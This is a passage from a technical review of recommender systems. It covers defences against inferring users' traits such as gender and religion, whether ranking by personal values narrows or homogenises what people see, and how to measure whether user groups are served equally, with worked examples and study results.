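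The epsilons in both studies by Müllner and colleagues apply to each like or rating separately. An epsilon of 0.1 for each of 95 films adds up to 9.5 for the whole history, which is weak protection for a trait that shows up across many films.

This helps explain why noise did so little to stop attribute inference in the 2026 study. Without noise, an attacker who had users' film ratings could infer gender with a balanced accuracy of 74.3%. That fell only to 72.7% with an epsilon of 1 for every rating, and to 71.8% with an epsilon of 0.1. The noise barely protected users' gender, and it made the predictions they received less accurate.

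Müllner and colleagues protected users' privacy better by adding noise only to the ratings most typical of a user's gender or age group. Adding noise to the most stereotypical 70% of ratings hid the trait better than adding it to all of them, and reduced accuracy no more than adding it to a random 70%. The noisy ratings made users' histories look more neutral. But the platform has to know users' private traits to find the stereotypical ratings, and the formal privacy guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the history. *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) also reports a good balance between accuracy and privacy from altering stereotypical items.

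Adding noise to recommendations can also protect users from someone who sees only those recommendations. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) describes mixing random items into the list, which made gender harder to infer but made the recommendations worse. Shuffling the list helped slightly. In a value-ranked feed, swapping posts with nearly equal scores could hide the exact weights of a user's values with little effect on the user.

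### Users with unusual tastes and short histories

Noise affects some users more than others. A 2024 study by Müllner and colleagues compared the fifth of users whose histories contained the smallest share of popular items with the fifth whose histories contained the largest. Without noise, one recommender gave the users with unusual tastes films that were 42% more popular than those in their own histories. With noise at an epsilon of 1, they were 116% more popular. For the users with mainstream tastes, the figure rose only from 53% to 73%.

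This "poor get poorer" effect appeared in most of the tests, though one recommender was an exception on the music data. A likely reason is that random changes can easily obscure the few choices that link a rare item to the people who would enjoy it, while popular items have enough data to withstand them.

Parsarad and Wagner also found that recommendations were least accurate for people with niche tastes, but in their tests strong noise during training often reduced the emphasis on popular items. They attribute this to the model becoming less able to tell popular items from obscure ones, so the list can look more varied while becoming less useful.

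People with short histories may also lose more. Recall on the grocery data fell even at an epsilon of 5, unlike on the film and music data. Müllner and colleagues suggest that this is because grocery shoppers had only 22 recorded likes on average, compared with 95 for film viewers and 116 for music listeners. The datasets also differ in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing users within one dataset would.

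Members of a small religious community whose tastes are rare on the platform may need privacy more than most users do, and may also lose more recommendation accuracy when the platform adds noise to protect their privacy.

### Removing a trait from learned vectors

Unlike noise, which blurs everything, trait removal tries to hide one trait and keep the rest. RAID, which Feng and colleagues developed against attacks on learned user vectors, does this during training. It first trains the recommender normally. It then groups the vectors by a trait such as gender, finds a common centre for the groups and adds a penalty that pulls each group's distribution towards that centre. If the distributions become identical, a vector contains no information about gender.

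Two restrictions limit the damage. The vectors of larger groups move less than those of smaller ones, which keeps the total change down. The common distribution must also stay spread out, because if all the vectors collapsed towards one point, the system would hide gender but lose the differences in taste that it needs for recommendations.

On MovieLens, RAID cut the attacker's balanced accuracy in inferring gender from 70–75% to 50%, the same as guessing, for all three recommenders. It usually worked on the other datasets too. The clearest exception was one recommender on Last.fm-360K, where accuracy for gender fell only from 73% to 64%.

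Across all the tests, RAID lowered ranking quality by 6.0% on average, compared with 59.4% for adding noise to finished vectors. Feng and colleagues tuned each method for its strongest defence, so milder noise would have reduced quality less. RAID's losses were larger in some tests, such as on MovieLens, where hiding gender lowered the quality of the top ten recommendations by about 12%.

RAID protects against outsiders who obtain the vectors, but not against the platform, which keeps the original choices and needs to know some users' traits to train the defence. Each additional trait needs its own penalty, and RAID can't handle a continuous trait, such as how religious someone is, unless the designer divides it into categories. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that removing a trait after training tends to lower recommendation quality, especially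 for traits with many categories. Religious affiliation would be one of these.

### When a value predicts religion

If a value predicts a user's religion, trait removal can't hide the religion completely without changing the value. This weakens the method's apparent advantage for value-aware ranking, which is hiding a user's religion while keeping their values.

Suppose the average weight for tradition is 0.6 among religious users and 0.2 among everyone else, with the same spread in both groups. If the groups are equally large, the common centre is 0.4, so religious users' weights move down by 0.2 and everyone else's move up by 0.2. A religious user who wants 0.7 and a non-religious user who wants 0.3 both end up at 0.5, and the system treats them the same although they asked for different weights.

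Protection distorts a minority's value profiles more than the majority's. If 20% of users are religious and larger groups' weights move less, as in RAID, the common centre is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28. Religious users' weights then fall by 0.32, while everyone else's rise by 0.08.

The same problem arises with learned vectors. If the vectors are distributed identically in both groups, anything the system computes from them alone will be too. Religious users would then get, on average, no more content about tradition than other users, even if they want more.

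Saroglou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between religiousness and tradition, which means religiousness accounts for about 0.45², or 20%, of the variation in tradition. If the relationship is linear, removing that part leaves the other 80%, including differences among religious users. Values with little connection to religion would barely change. The method therefore suits some combinations of traits and values much better than others.

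Feng and colleagues tested how well RAID predicted users' choices, mostly while hiding gender or age. A designer who wanted to hide religion would also need to measure value alignment before and after removing it, separately for religious and non-religious users. A safer design would keep the exact value weights on the user's device and send the platform only a vector with the trait removed, which the platform would use to choose a shortlist. The device could then rank the shortlist by the user's real values, but the shortlist might contain too few suitable posts.

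### Collecting and sharing less

A platform can also reduce the risk by keeping less data. Parsarad and Wagner cite work showing that a few carefully selected interactions can be enough for good personalisation. But shortening a history can make a recommender easier to manipulate with fake data.

For a value profile, the platform could delete the questionnaire answers after calculating the weights, or replace nine-position sliders with "more", "no change" and "less". Either change would leave less detail for a thief to steal. But even a small profile can be sensitive. A single choice of "more" for tradition may reveal more about someone than hundreds of clicks on cookery videos.

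Companies can also remove details before sharing data with outside firms. Beková and Alves rewrote film descriptions to leave out names and other direct identifiers, then made new embeddings from them. With 1,000 candidate films, the matching score of an attacker who had only titles fell from at least 0.78 to between 0.12 and 0.17. An attacker who had separate plot descriptions still scored between 0.43 and 0.51. The rewritten descriptions also made the recommender worse at predicting ratings and ranking films.

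Deleting data later protects users less reliably than not collecting it. A trained model may still reflect a user's choices after the platform deletes the original records. Some methods try to remove that influence without retraining the whole model, but Parsarad and Wagner note that these methods aren't guaranteed to remove everything sensitive about a user.

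## Whether ranking by values narrows what people see

Ranking by values could narrow what people see in two ways. Each person's recommendations may become less varied, or different people's recommendations may become more alike (homogenisation). Either can happen without the other. If a service recommends the same ten very different films to everyone, each person gets a varied list, but all the lists are identical. Recommending ten westerns to one person and ten musicals to another gives them both narrow lists that don't overlap.

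### Measuring the two effects

The writer Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for personalisation that keeps people away from content outside their preferences. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) proposed one that separates filter bubbles from homogenisation.

They give every item a position on a numerical scale of genre, which could run from light comedy at 0 to bleak drama at 1. For each user, they calculate the average position of the items consumed and the variance, which measures how widely those items spread around the average. Then

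between-user diversity = variance of the users' averages

within-user diversity = average of the users' variances

filter-bubble effect = between-user diversity / within-user diversity

Suppose Ana's films average 0.2 and Ben's average 0.8, and the variance within each person's films is 0.01. Both averages are 0.3 from the midpoint, so between-user diversity is 0.3² = 0.09 and the filter-bubble effect is 0.09/0.01 = 9. A new recommender then moves the averages to 0.45 and 0.55 but leaves the variance within each person's films unchanged. Between-user diversity falls to 0.05² = 0.0025, and the filter-bubble effect falls to 0.25. It falls because Ana's and Ben's films have become more alike, even though neither person is watching a wider range than before.

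The ratio would also fall if Ana and Ben kept their different averages and each watched a wider range of films. If the variance within each person's films rose to 0.09, the ratio would be 1. To tell the two cases apart, Anwar and colleagues also measure homogeneity, which they define as 1/√(between-user diversity² + within-user diversity²). In this example, homogeneity starts at about 11. It rises to 97 when Ana's and Ben's averages converge, and falls to 8 when each of them watches a wider range.

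Averages can still mislead, because someone who watches only films at 0.5 has the same average as someone who alternates between films at 0 and 1, although the two may never watch the same film. The Jaccard index measures overlap directly, by dividing the number of items two people share by the number that either of them has. Two lists of ten films with four in common contain 16 different films, so their index is 4/16, or 0.25.

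### What simulations predict

In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) simulated users who each choose 20 items from a catalogue of 200, and used the Jaccard index, a measure of overlap between sets. Trying one item teaches a user something about similar ones. In an example with four items, a user who gets a value of 0.5 from one item expects 0.25 from each of its neighbours and 0.125 from the item furthest away. Users therefore narrow their choices even without a recommender. Cautious users may stay close to an item they disliked, because they at least know what to expect there.

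The simulated recommender combines how much people in general value each item with what each user already expects. Its recommendations lead users to parts of the catalogue they would not have tried, so each person's choices become more varied. But the recommendations lead everyone to similar parts, so different users' choices overlap more.

Anwar and colleagues found the same convergence between users, but no comparable gain in variety for individuals. They simulated 1,000 users choosing one item in each of 100 rounds, with noisy impressions of each item's quality and genre. The three recommenders that relied on what people had consumed before brought users' averages much closer together, but left the variety within each user's consumption about the same overall. Users with unusual tastes consumed a wider range because popular items drew them towards the mainstream, while mainstream users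 consumed a narrower one. Most of the simulated users had fairly mainstream tastes, so mainstream items got the most views, and the recommenders then promoted those items further.

Another recommender in the same simulation told users the true genre of each item. Users then stayed closer to their own tastes, so each person's range narrowed and the differences between people grew.

Neither simulation includes personal values, but the contrast suggests that the effect of a value profile depends on how a system uses it. A system that combines value weights with correct value labels has accurate information about each item, much as users did when they knew the true genre. It could produce narrow feeds that differ a lot from one person to the next. A system that instead uses profiles to find similar people and recommend what they chose is more likely to make users alike.

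Narrower consumption isn't always worse for the user. In the simulation by Aridor and colleagues, users who didn't mind risk and received no recommendations tended to be less satisfied when their choices were more varied. Some of that variety came from moving away from items they had disliked.

### A test on book recommendations

For the master's thesis *On the Same Page?* at Delft University of Technology, Doting (2026) added value profiles to four book recommenders and measured what changed. The data were 17,673 readers' reviews of 25,475 books, about 1.4 million reviews in English, from Goodreads, a site for rating and reviewing books.

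The readers had not filled in a values questionnaire, so Doting estimated their values with the Personal Values Dictionary, which links 1,080 English words to Schwartz's ten original values. A program counted the words for each value in all of a reader's reviews, then subtracted the average across the ten values to show which ones the reader's language emphasises relative to the others. It did the same for the descriptions of the books that each recommender suggested. Doting measured value alignment by comparing the two orderings of the ten values, using a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties.

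These profiles are rough. In a preliminary test on poetry reviews, the correlation between the same readers' scores in different years averaged 0.08, compared with 0.32 in the dictionary's original validation. The correlation rose to a level similar to the original validation's when Doting included only readers with at least four reviews a year, so the main study used that threshold. Even with enough text, the dictionary's developers had found that its scores for security, conformity and power did not match questionnaire scores.

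The profile entered each recommender in a different way:

- UserKNN finds the ten readers most similar to a given reader and recommends books they liked. Doting changed the measure of similarity to a weighted average of similar ratings and similar value profiles.
- BPRMF learns an embedding for every reader and every book. Doting converted the value profile into the same dimensions and added it to the reader's embedding.
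- DeepFM is a neural network that looks for combinations of features that predict a choice. It received the profile as extra features.
- SASRec predicts a reader's next book from the order of their earlier ones. It received the profile at the last step, just before making its prediction.

None of the four received value labels for the books, so they had to learn from past ratings which books appeal to readers with a given profile. Doting then tested them on the most recent tenth of each reader's reviews, and counted a book as relevant if the reader gave it four or five stars. The table shows each result without and with value profiles.

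| Recommender | Value alignment (tau) | Accuracy (NDCG, top ten) | Share of catalogue recommended to anyone | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 0.269 → 0.327 | 0.0177 → 0.0096 | 58% → 39% | 0.859 → 0.943 |
| BPRMF (equal training) | 0.336 → 0.352 | 0.0105 → 0.0104 | 30% → 27% | 0.957 → 0.965 |
| DeepFM | 0.133 → 0.128 | 0.0036 → 0.0020 | 0.7% → 0.6% | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| SASRec | 0.289 → 0.327 | 0.0250 → 0.0175 | 89% → 48% | 0.857 → 0.940 |

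### How much alignment improved

Without value profiles, alignment averaged 0.24 across the four recommenders (counting a shorter first run of BPRMF), which Doting calls weak. Some of that alignment probably doesn't come from personalisation. DeepFM used only about 170 books and recommended one of them, *Okay for Now*, to roughly nine in ten readers, yet its lists had an alignment of 0.13. Nearly identical lists can score above zero because reviews and book descriptions both contain, on average, many words linked to benevolence and few linked to tradition. Comparing each list with the profile of a randomly chosen other reader would show how much of the alignment is personal.

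Adding profiles raised alignment in three of the four recommenders, by small but statistically significant amounts. Ten values make 45 pairs, so SASRec's gain of 0.04 means that roughly one more pair of values was in the same order in the reader's profile and the recommended books. Alignment rose in every recommender for 1,356 readers and fell in every one for 824. If each rise or fall had been a coin toss, each group would have had about 1,100 readers.

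Unequal training can distort a comparison like this, as BPRMF shows. In the first run, its alignment was 0.269 in the ordinary version and 0.352 in the version with profiles, a gain of 31%. But the software stopped training when a model no longer seemed to be improving, which happened after 20 passes through the data for the ordinary version and 70 for the version with profiles. When Doting trained both for 70 passes, the ordinary version reached 0.336 and the gain shrank to 5%. The extra training on ordinary ratings had therefore raised alignment about four times as much as adding the profiles did.

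The longer training reversed another result. In the first run, profiles seemed to raise the share of the catalogue that BPRMF recommended from 6% to 27%. With equal training, they lowered it from 30% to 27%. SASRec's two versions had similar amounts of training (136 and 127 passes), so unequal training doesn't explain its results.

### How concentrated the recommendations became

Concentration changed most in SASRec. With profiles, it recommended about 12,200 different books across all readers, down from about 22,700 without them. The Gini index rose from 0.86 to 0.94, which means that a small number of books also made up a larger share of the recommendations.

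Doting didn't measure the overlap between readers' lists, but the counts for individual books suggest that it grew. Adding profiles to SASRec raised the number of readers who were recommended *Harry Potter and the Cursed Child* from 1,573 to 3,671, out of about 17,600. The chance that two randomly chosen readers would both get it therefore rose from about 0.8% to 4.4%. Adding up these chances for each version's ten most recommended books shows that two readers would share an average of 0.04 of those books without profiles and 0.20 with them.

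Yet the variety within each list hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference in genre between two books on the same SASRec list went from 0.51 without profiles to 0.50 with them. But the share of genres on a list that were new to the reader fell from 13% to 6%, and different readers got the same books more often. UserKNN's recommendations also became more concentrated, but its share of new genres rose from 4% to 8%.

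Accuracy, measured by NDCG, also fell, by 30% for SASRec and 46% for UserKNN, although NDCG doesn't count good books that readers never picked up. Doting also seems to have used the same tuned settings for both versions of each recommender, and those settings may not have suited the versions with profiles.

### Why value profiles can make lists more alike

A value profile contains much less information than a reading history. Each of Doting's profiles had ten numbers, while the readers had reviewed an average of 78 books each. Someone who reads Scandinavian crime and someone who reads historical romance may have the same profile if both write about freedom and family. The more weight a recommender gives the profile, the more similar its recommendations to them will be.

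Choosing neighbours partly by values probably favours bestsellers directly in UserKNN. Readers with similar values may have read quite different books, so a group of ten neighbours chosen this way is closer to a random sample of readers, who are most likely to have popular books in common. With value profiles, the average popularity of UserKNN's recommendations almost doubled, and the number of readers who were recommended *The Fault in Our Stars*, the most popular book in the data, rose from 670 to 3,466.

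Doting suggests that popular books are also safe matches for many profiles. A recommender has data from many kinds of readers who enjoyed a bestseller, but may have only a few ratings for an obscure novel that would better suit a particular reader's values. Doting also cites a 2025 simulation by Huang and colleagues in which adding psychological information, including values, made each list less varied and recommendations less evenly spread across items.

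However, these results don't show that values themselves cause the concentration, because any extra information only loosely related to reading might do the same. A researcher could test this by assigning each reader someone else's value profile. If the recommendations became just as concentrated, the added noise would be the cause.

Personalisation can also broaden what people see when it replaces a ranking that already favours popular items. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a test on a news site whose standard ranking gave a lot of weight to popularity. The articles recommended to readers with personalisation were less popular than those shown to the control group. The test didn't involve personal values, but it shows that the effect of personalisation depends on the ranking it replaces. SASRec without profiles already recommended 89% of its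 catalogue, so its variety had much more room to fall than to rise.

Systems that use value weights can make feeds similar for a different reason, which is that all users share the same labeller. If two users both raise the weight on caring and have the same posts available, the posts with the highest labels for caring come first for both of them, even if they would disagree about which posts are caring. Posts that strongly express several values are especially likely to spread, because they can score highly for users who have raised different values. Personalised labels would reduce this similarity.

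The slider experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gives a hint of convergence. On average, re-ranking increased the strength of openness-to-change values by 3.83 points, conservation values by 1.31, and self-transcendence values by more than either. But an average shift in one direction doesn't show that people's feeds became more alike, because some may have moved much further than others. Each person's posts also came from their own For You feed, which limits how much two people's feeds could overlap, whereas Doting's readers all drew on one catalogue.

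### Shutting out rival values

The opposite worry is that people will use value controls to remove whatever challenges them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that users may end up seeing only posts that reinforce their views. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, within-user diversity would fall and between-user diversity would rise, and both changes would strengthen the filter-bubble effect.

Ranking posts by a weighted sum of values can easily narrow what people see. In the experiments on X, people saw only the top 20 posts from pools of roughly 150 to 270, so a user who gave tradition a weight of −1 might never see a post about it.

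Feeds can also become one-sided by accident, because the weights determine how posts rank rather than what share of the feed each value gets. Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and tradition to 0.5, hoping for about two posts on caring for every one on tradition. A post that expresses only tradition can score at most 6 × 0.5 = 3, so every post labelled 4 or more for caring ranks above it. If the pool has 20 posts labelled that high for caring, the user's first 20 posts may include none that are mainly about tradition.

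The evidence that people deliberately shut out rival values is weak so far. In the slider experiment, people tended slightly to avoid raising values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle together (the correlation between how far apart two values were and the product of their weights averaged −0.15). Re-ranking also raised the average strength of all 19 values, as labeled by GPT-4o. Politics may be different, since the feeds that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences contained fewer tweets from the other side.

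Any narrowing could also build up over time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask whether a platform's engagement model would learn from people's clicks in a value-ranked feed and then select more posts with the same values. If so, the pool of posts to rank would narrow, and moving the slider back would not immediately restore the variety. Their participants used the system for a single session, and Doting tested the book recommenders only on past data, so neither project could observe this feedback loop.

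### Limits on muting and bridging rankings

As one remedy, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose restricting how far users can change the amount of a value in their feeds, with limits based on what the rest of the population sees. For example, if posts about tradition make up between 2% and 20% of most people's feeds, a user who mutes tradition would still see one such post in every 50.

This would prevent people from removing a value completely. But if many people muted tradition, the lower limit would fall too, unless the platform fixed it in advance. The limit would also keep people with unusual values closer to everyone else, so it could reduce filter bubbles partly by making users more alike. And it would override a deliberate request, which may be hard to justify to someone who mutes a value because posts about it distress them.

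Their other proposal is a bridging ranking, which looks for posts that express values a user doesn't share but that many people still appreciate. One simple way to do this is to score each post by its approval in the group that likes it least. Suppose 80% of people who put tradition first approve of one post, but only 10% of people who put novelty first do. Another post is approved by 50% of the first group and 45% of the second. The second post ranks higher, because its lower figure is 45% and the first post's is 10%.

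Bridging would expose people to rival values in a form they are more likely to accept. However, the posts that one user accepts would often be acceptable to others too, so relying heavily on a bridging score could again show everyone the same content. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested neither proposal.

### Calibrated lists and diversity terms

Calibration makes the mix in a list match the proportions in a user's profile. For the user who wanted caring and tradition in a ratio of two to one, a calibrated feed would have about 13 posts on caring and seven on tradition among the first 20, if the pool had enough of both. This would fix the accidental loss of tradition without overriding anything the user asked for. Calibration wouldn't bring back a value the user had muted, and two people with the same profile could still get the same posts. Neither Jahanbakhsh and colleagues nor Doting tested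 calibrated lists.

A diversity term changes the score itself, such as by subtracting points from a post that resembles those ranked above it. MySky, for example, penalizes repeated topics and authors. A value-aware ranker could penalize posts that express the same values as those above them.

Anwar and colleagues tested two ways of encouraging diversity in simulations, using genres instead of values. The first recommends items that are popular for their genre. It scores each item by subtracting the genre's average views from the item's views, then dividing by the genre's standard deviation. For example, a documentary with 300 views scores 4 if its genre has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. A thriller with 1,000 views scores only 0.5 if its genre has an average of 900 and a standard deviation of 200. Compared with having no recommender, this method gave each user a much wider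 range but brought users' averages closer together.

The second method favours items that seem good and are far from the mainstream. In simulation, it widened the range of items that mainstream users consumed, while users with unusual tastes stayed close to their own preferences. Both kinds of diversity rose, but the filter-bubble effect also grew because differences between users increased by a larger proportion. When the researchers made the method favour niche items much more strongly, users began to ignore its recommendations.

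Anwar and colleagues recommend neither always raising nor always lowering the filter-bubble effect. A news service may want its readers to share some stories and also see a range of views, while a bookshop has less reason to want everyone to read the same novel.

The right remedy also depends on which kind of narrowing a system causes. The variety within SASRec's lists barely changed when Doting added value profiles, so a diversity term applied to each list separately would have had little to correct. To reduce the overlap between readers' lists, the recommender would need a rule that applies across all of them, such as a cap on how many readers can be recommended the same book.

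## Measuring whether user groups are served equally

A recommender can raise average value alignment while lowering it for some users. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users and an average alignment of 0.27, measured with Kendall's tau. After the platform adds value profiles to its recommender, alignment rises to 0.35 for 900 users and falls to 0.20 for the other 100. The average rises to 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.335, which doesn't reveal the loss for those 100 users.

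User-group fairness is how equally a recommender serves different groups of its users. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, notes that fairness has no universal definition and that researchers have adopted many measures without analysing their limits. An evaluator has to choose the groups, the benefit to measure and how to compare the groups, and each choice can change the result.

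### Which groups and which benefit

Studies usually compare demographic groups, such as men and women. Intersectional groups combine traits, as in "women over 60", and can reveal problems that single traits hide, but they quickly become tiny as traits are added. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) divided 523 job seekers into 36 groups by degree, experience and field of study. The median group had seven people, and the smallest had one.

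An evaluator can also group people by their values, for example to check whether a system serves people who put power first as well as it serves those who put caring first. Doting couldn't compare demographic groups because the Goodreads data lacked the necessary details. Instead, it used a clustering algorithm to split the readers' value profiles into two groups of similar size, one of which emphasized benevolence much more. Adding the profiles was not significantly more likely to improve alignment for one group than for the other. Two broad clusters could still hide a small group with unusual values. The clusters also came from the same word counts as the profiles, so a reader with a wrong profile could end up in the wrong group.

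An evaluator can compare how much user groups benefit in relevance, value alignment, satisfaction or control. NDCG measures relevance, and surveys can measure satisfaction. For control, an evaluator could repeat the recognition test from the slider experiments and compare how often users in each group identify the feed that follows their settings. Adding value profiles to SASRec raised alignment but lowered accuracy, so a group can gain on one measure and lose on another.

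Alignment scores are also hard to compare directly between groups, because readers with typical profiles may score fairly well even when a recommender, such as DeepFM, gives everyone nearly the same list. Comparing how much each group's score changes partly avoids this problem.

### Gaps, minimums and spread

The table shows the simplest measures for the invented platform, assuming that both groups start at 0.27 and that individual scores within each group always have a standard deviation of 0.2.

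| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | highest group average − lowest group average | 0 | 0.15 |
| Worst-off group | lowest group average | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Between-group variance | sum over groups of: share of users × (group average − overall average)² | 0 | 0.002 |
| Within-group variance | sum over groups of: share of users × variance inside the group | 0.04 | 0.04 |

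The gap doesn't show whether anyone is well served. If the platform worsened recommendations for the 900 users until they also scored 0.20, the gap would disappear and nobody would be better off. With many small groups, the gap can also be large by chance. One language model in the job test by Rampisela and colleagues had an average NDCG of only 0.041, but a gap of 0.5 between the best and worst groups. A lucky recommendation to a group of one or two people can produce a gap that large.

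The worst-off group's score doesn't measure how well a system serves everyone else, and it can't distinguish between systems that each fail at least one group completely. Rampisela and colleagues used the average of the worst-off quarter of groups, which was zero in all eight of their job tests. A low score also doesn't show whether the recommender neglects a group or the group's tastes are hard to predict.

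Between-group and within-group variance add up to the total variance across users. In the example, between-group variance is only about 5% of the total because the group that lost is small, so an evaluator who looked only at this share could overlook a serious loss for 100 people. Within-group variance shows differences that group averages hide. If half of each group scored 0.1 and the other half 0.5, both groups would average 0.3 and the gap between them would be zero.

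Rampisela and colleagues made a similar comparison using the Gini index, which here measures how unequally users benefit rather than how unequally a system recommends items. For one film recommender, the index was 0.13 between groups and 0.71 between individuals. Some inequality between individuals was unavoidable because about 62% of users had no relevant film among their ten recommendations.

### Changing one trait and keeping the rest

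A counterfactual test changes one trait, such as the gender stated in a prompt, and keeps everything else the same. The evaluator can then measure either of two things:

change in output = 1 − Jaccard index of the two lists (their overlap)

change in benefit = benefit of the list with the trait − benefit of the list without it

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate tests of output similarity from tests of user benefit in their survey, *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*. They warn that a change in output isn't necessarily unfair, because it may reflect a real difference in preferences.

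*CFaiRLLM* (Deldjoo and Di Noia, 2024) illustrates the difference between changed recommendations and worse ones with a user who has enjoyed comedy and action films from 1977 to 1998. When the prompt says the user is female, most of the recommended films change, but the new list matches the user's known tastes as well as the old one did. When it says the user is a teenage girl, the list stays close to the original but loses the only two films that matched those tastes. A test of output similarity would flag the first change and might pass the second, although only the second makes the recommendations worse.

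Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Ma and colleagues found that many fairness studies report only one run, so some of the differences between groups could be random. An evaluator should first repeat the unchanged prompt to see how much the recommendations vary. Even after a trait is removed from the prompt, the model may infer it from a name, an occupation or a writing style.

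One fairness test changes a user's recorded religion and checks whether the feed stays the same. This test can be meaningless for a feed ranked by value weights. The weighted sum doesn't include religion, so the feed would pass even if its labels missed one religion's traditions.

### Whether every group gains from personalisation

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a different standard for models that use personal traits. Every group should do at least as well with personalisation as without it:

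gain for a group = its error rate without the personal data − its error rate with it

The gain must be zero or more for every group, and no group should get better predictions by claiming to be another group. If either condition fails, some people would do better to withhold their traits or lie about them.

Adding age and sex to a model that screens 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea lowered its overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. But it raised the rate from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

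One cause of such losses is that a simple model adds together separate corrections for age and sex. In an invented example by Suriyakumar and colleagues, young men and older women have a condition, while young women and older men don't. A model without personal data predicts that nobody has it, which is wrong for 50 of the 101 people. The best model with separate corrections for age and sex is wrong for only 24 people, but they include every young woman. A recommender that made separate adjustments for young users and religious users could misjudge young religious users in the same way.

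For value-aware ranking, the gain can be measured as the change in alignment. On the invented platform, this is +0.08 for the larger group and −0.07 for the smaller one, so the system fails to serve the two groups equally. Both versions of the recommender need the same amount of training. Otherwise, the comparison can exaggerate the gain, as it did in Doting's first run of BPRMF.

This test requires that no group is harmed, which is weaker than requiring equality. If alignment had risen to 0.50 for the larger group and 0.28 for the smaller one, the system would have passed despite a gap of 0.22. The test is still stricter than asking whether personalisation helps on average. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) presents a test of whether a personalised policy would do better overall than giving everyone the best single option. A policy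 could pass that test even if it harmed a minority.

### How many people a group needs

All these comparisons are uncertain when groups are small. Doting's results for SASRec imply that individual changes in alignment had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If that also held on the invented platform, the margin of error for the group of 100 would be about 0.06, so its loss of 0.07 would probably be real. With 20 people, the margin would be about 0.13, and the same loss could easily be due to chance.

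Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, calculated how large groups must be before any test can reliably show that all of them gain. If individual gains follow a bell curve and the groups are equal in size,

minimum group size = (σ²/ε²) × ln(1 + 4d(1 − 2v)²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual gains, ε is the smallest gain worth detecting (not the privacy budget), d is the number of groups and v is the highest acceptable error rate for the test. With σ = 0.3, ε = 0.02 and v = 25%, two groups need about 250 people each and eight groups need about 500 each. No test can be reliable with smaller groups, and a test with groups of this size may still be unreliable.

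Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a prediction was correct, can require far more people. Detecting a gain of one percentage point takes about 11,000 people in each of two groups, according to a corresponding formula for these outcomes.

Cornelis and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether hospital patients will stay longer than three days. Adding age and race lowered the overall error rate by about 0.3 percentage points, but raised it by 2.2 points for the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. They asked whether the error rate fell by at least 0.2 points for every group. With these data, even the best test of this could be wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The apparent harm is worrying, but it doesn't settle whether personalisation helps every group. A platform that found no harm in a group of similar size would have equally little reason to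 conclude that there was none.

### When groups want different things

To serve groups with different values equally well, a feed has to show them different mixes of posts. Suppose religious users want 20% of their posts to be about tradition, and other users want 5%. If the feed showed everyone 8%, religious users would get less than half of what they want.

*A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness* (Deldjoo and Nazary, 2024) describes evaluating systems that don't use sensitive traits by comparing their recommendations with a target distribution chosen in advance. For value-aware ranking, the target could be the mix that each group says it wants. But this assumes that the evaluator knows what people want, an assumption that Ma and colleagues identify as the main weakness of tests based on benefit.

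The problem is worse if the evaluator relies on the system's own value profiles. Suppose the platform has rarely shown religious users posts about tradition, and infers from their few clicks that they want such posts to make up only 8% of their feeds, when they would ask for 20%. A feed with 8% would still score high on value alignment because it matches the mistaken profiles perfectly.

A feed that shows women more posts about caring may reflect their stated values or a stereotype. To check, an evaluator could compare men and women who gave the same questionnaire answers. If the women still get more posts about caring, differences in their stated values don't explain it. In Deldjoo and Di Noia's example of stereotyping, a fan of action films who mentions being a middle-aged woman gets *Eat Pray Love* instead of *John Wick*.

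A fair test therefore needs evidence that the recommender didn't use, such as a questionnaire, a recognition test or a satisfaction survey. None of these is perfect, since groups may, for example, use a satisfaction scale differently. A language model could rate the feeds instead, but Ma and colleagues warn that this may add the model's own bias unless researchers check its ratings against human judgements.

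### Finding out who belongs to which group

A platform that never learns which users are religious can't check whether it serves them worse than other users. Privacy protection and fairness audits therefore conflict, and European law restricts collecting data on several relevant traits. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that measuring performance across racial groups requires data on race, even if the model doesn't use it. They recommend telling people that the data will be used only for evaluation.

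The simplest option is to ask users to volunteer their demographic details. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did this alongside their value questionnaires, but their participants had joined a study through a recruitment service, and ordinary users may be less willing to share. Those who volunteer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose that, of the 100 people who lost alignment, 40 volunteer and have an average alignment of 0.26, while the other 60 average 0.16. The true average is 0.20, but an audit of the volunteers would give 0.26 and miss most of the loss.

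A platform can also guess group membership from a proxy, such as names, locations or viewing habits. Wrong guesses mix the groups and make the gap look smaller. Suppose the proxy is right for 80% of people in each group on the invented platform. It assigns 260 people to the smaller group, of whom 80 belong there and 180 don't. Their average alignment is (80 × 0.20 + 180 × 0.35)/260, or about 0.304. The other 740 people average about 0.346. The gap appears to be about 0.04 instead of 0.15. Both groups also seem to have gained from a starting point of 0.27, so the system wrongly passes the personalisation test.

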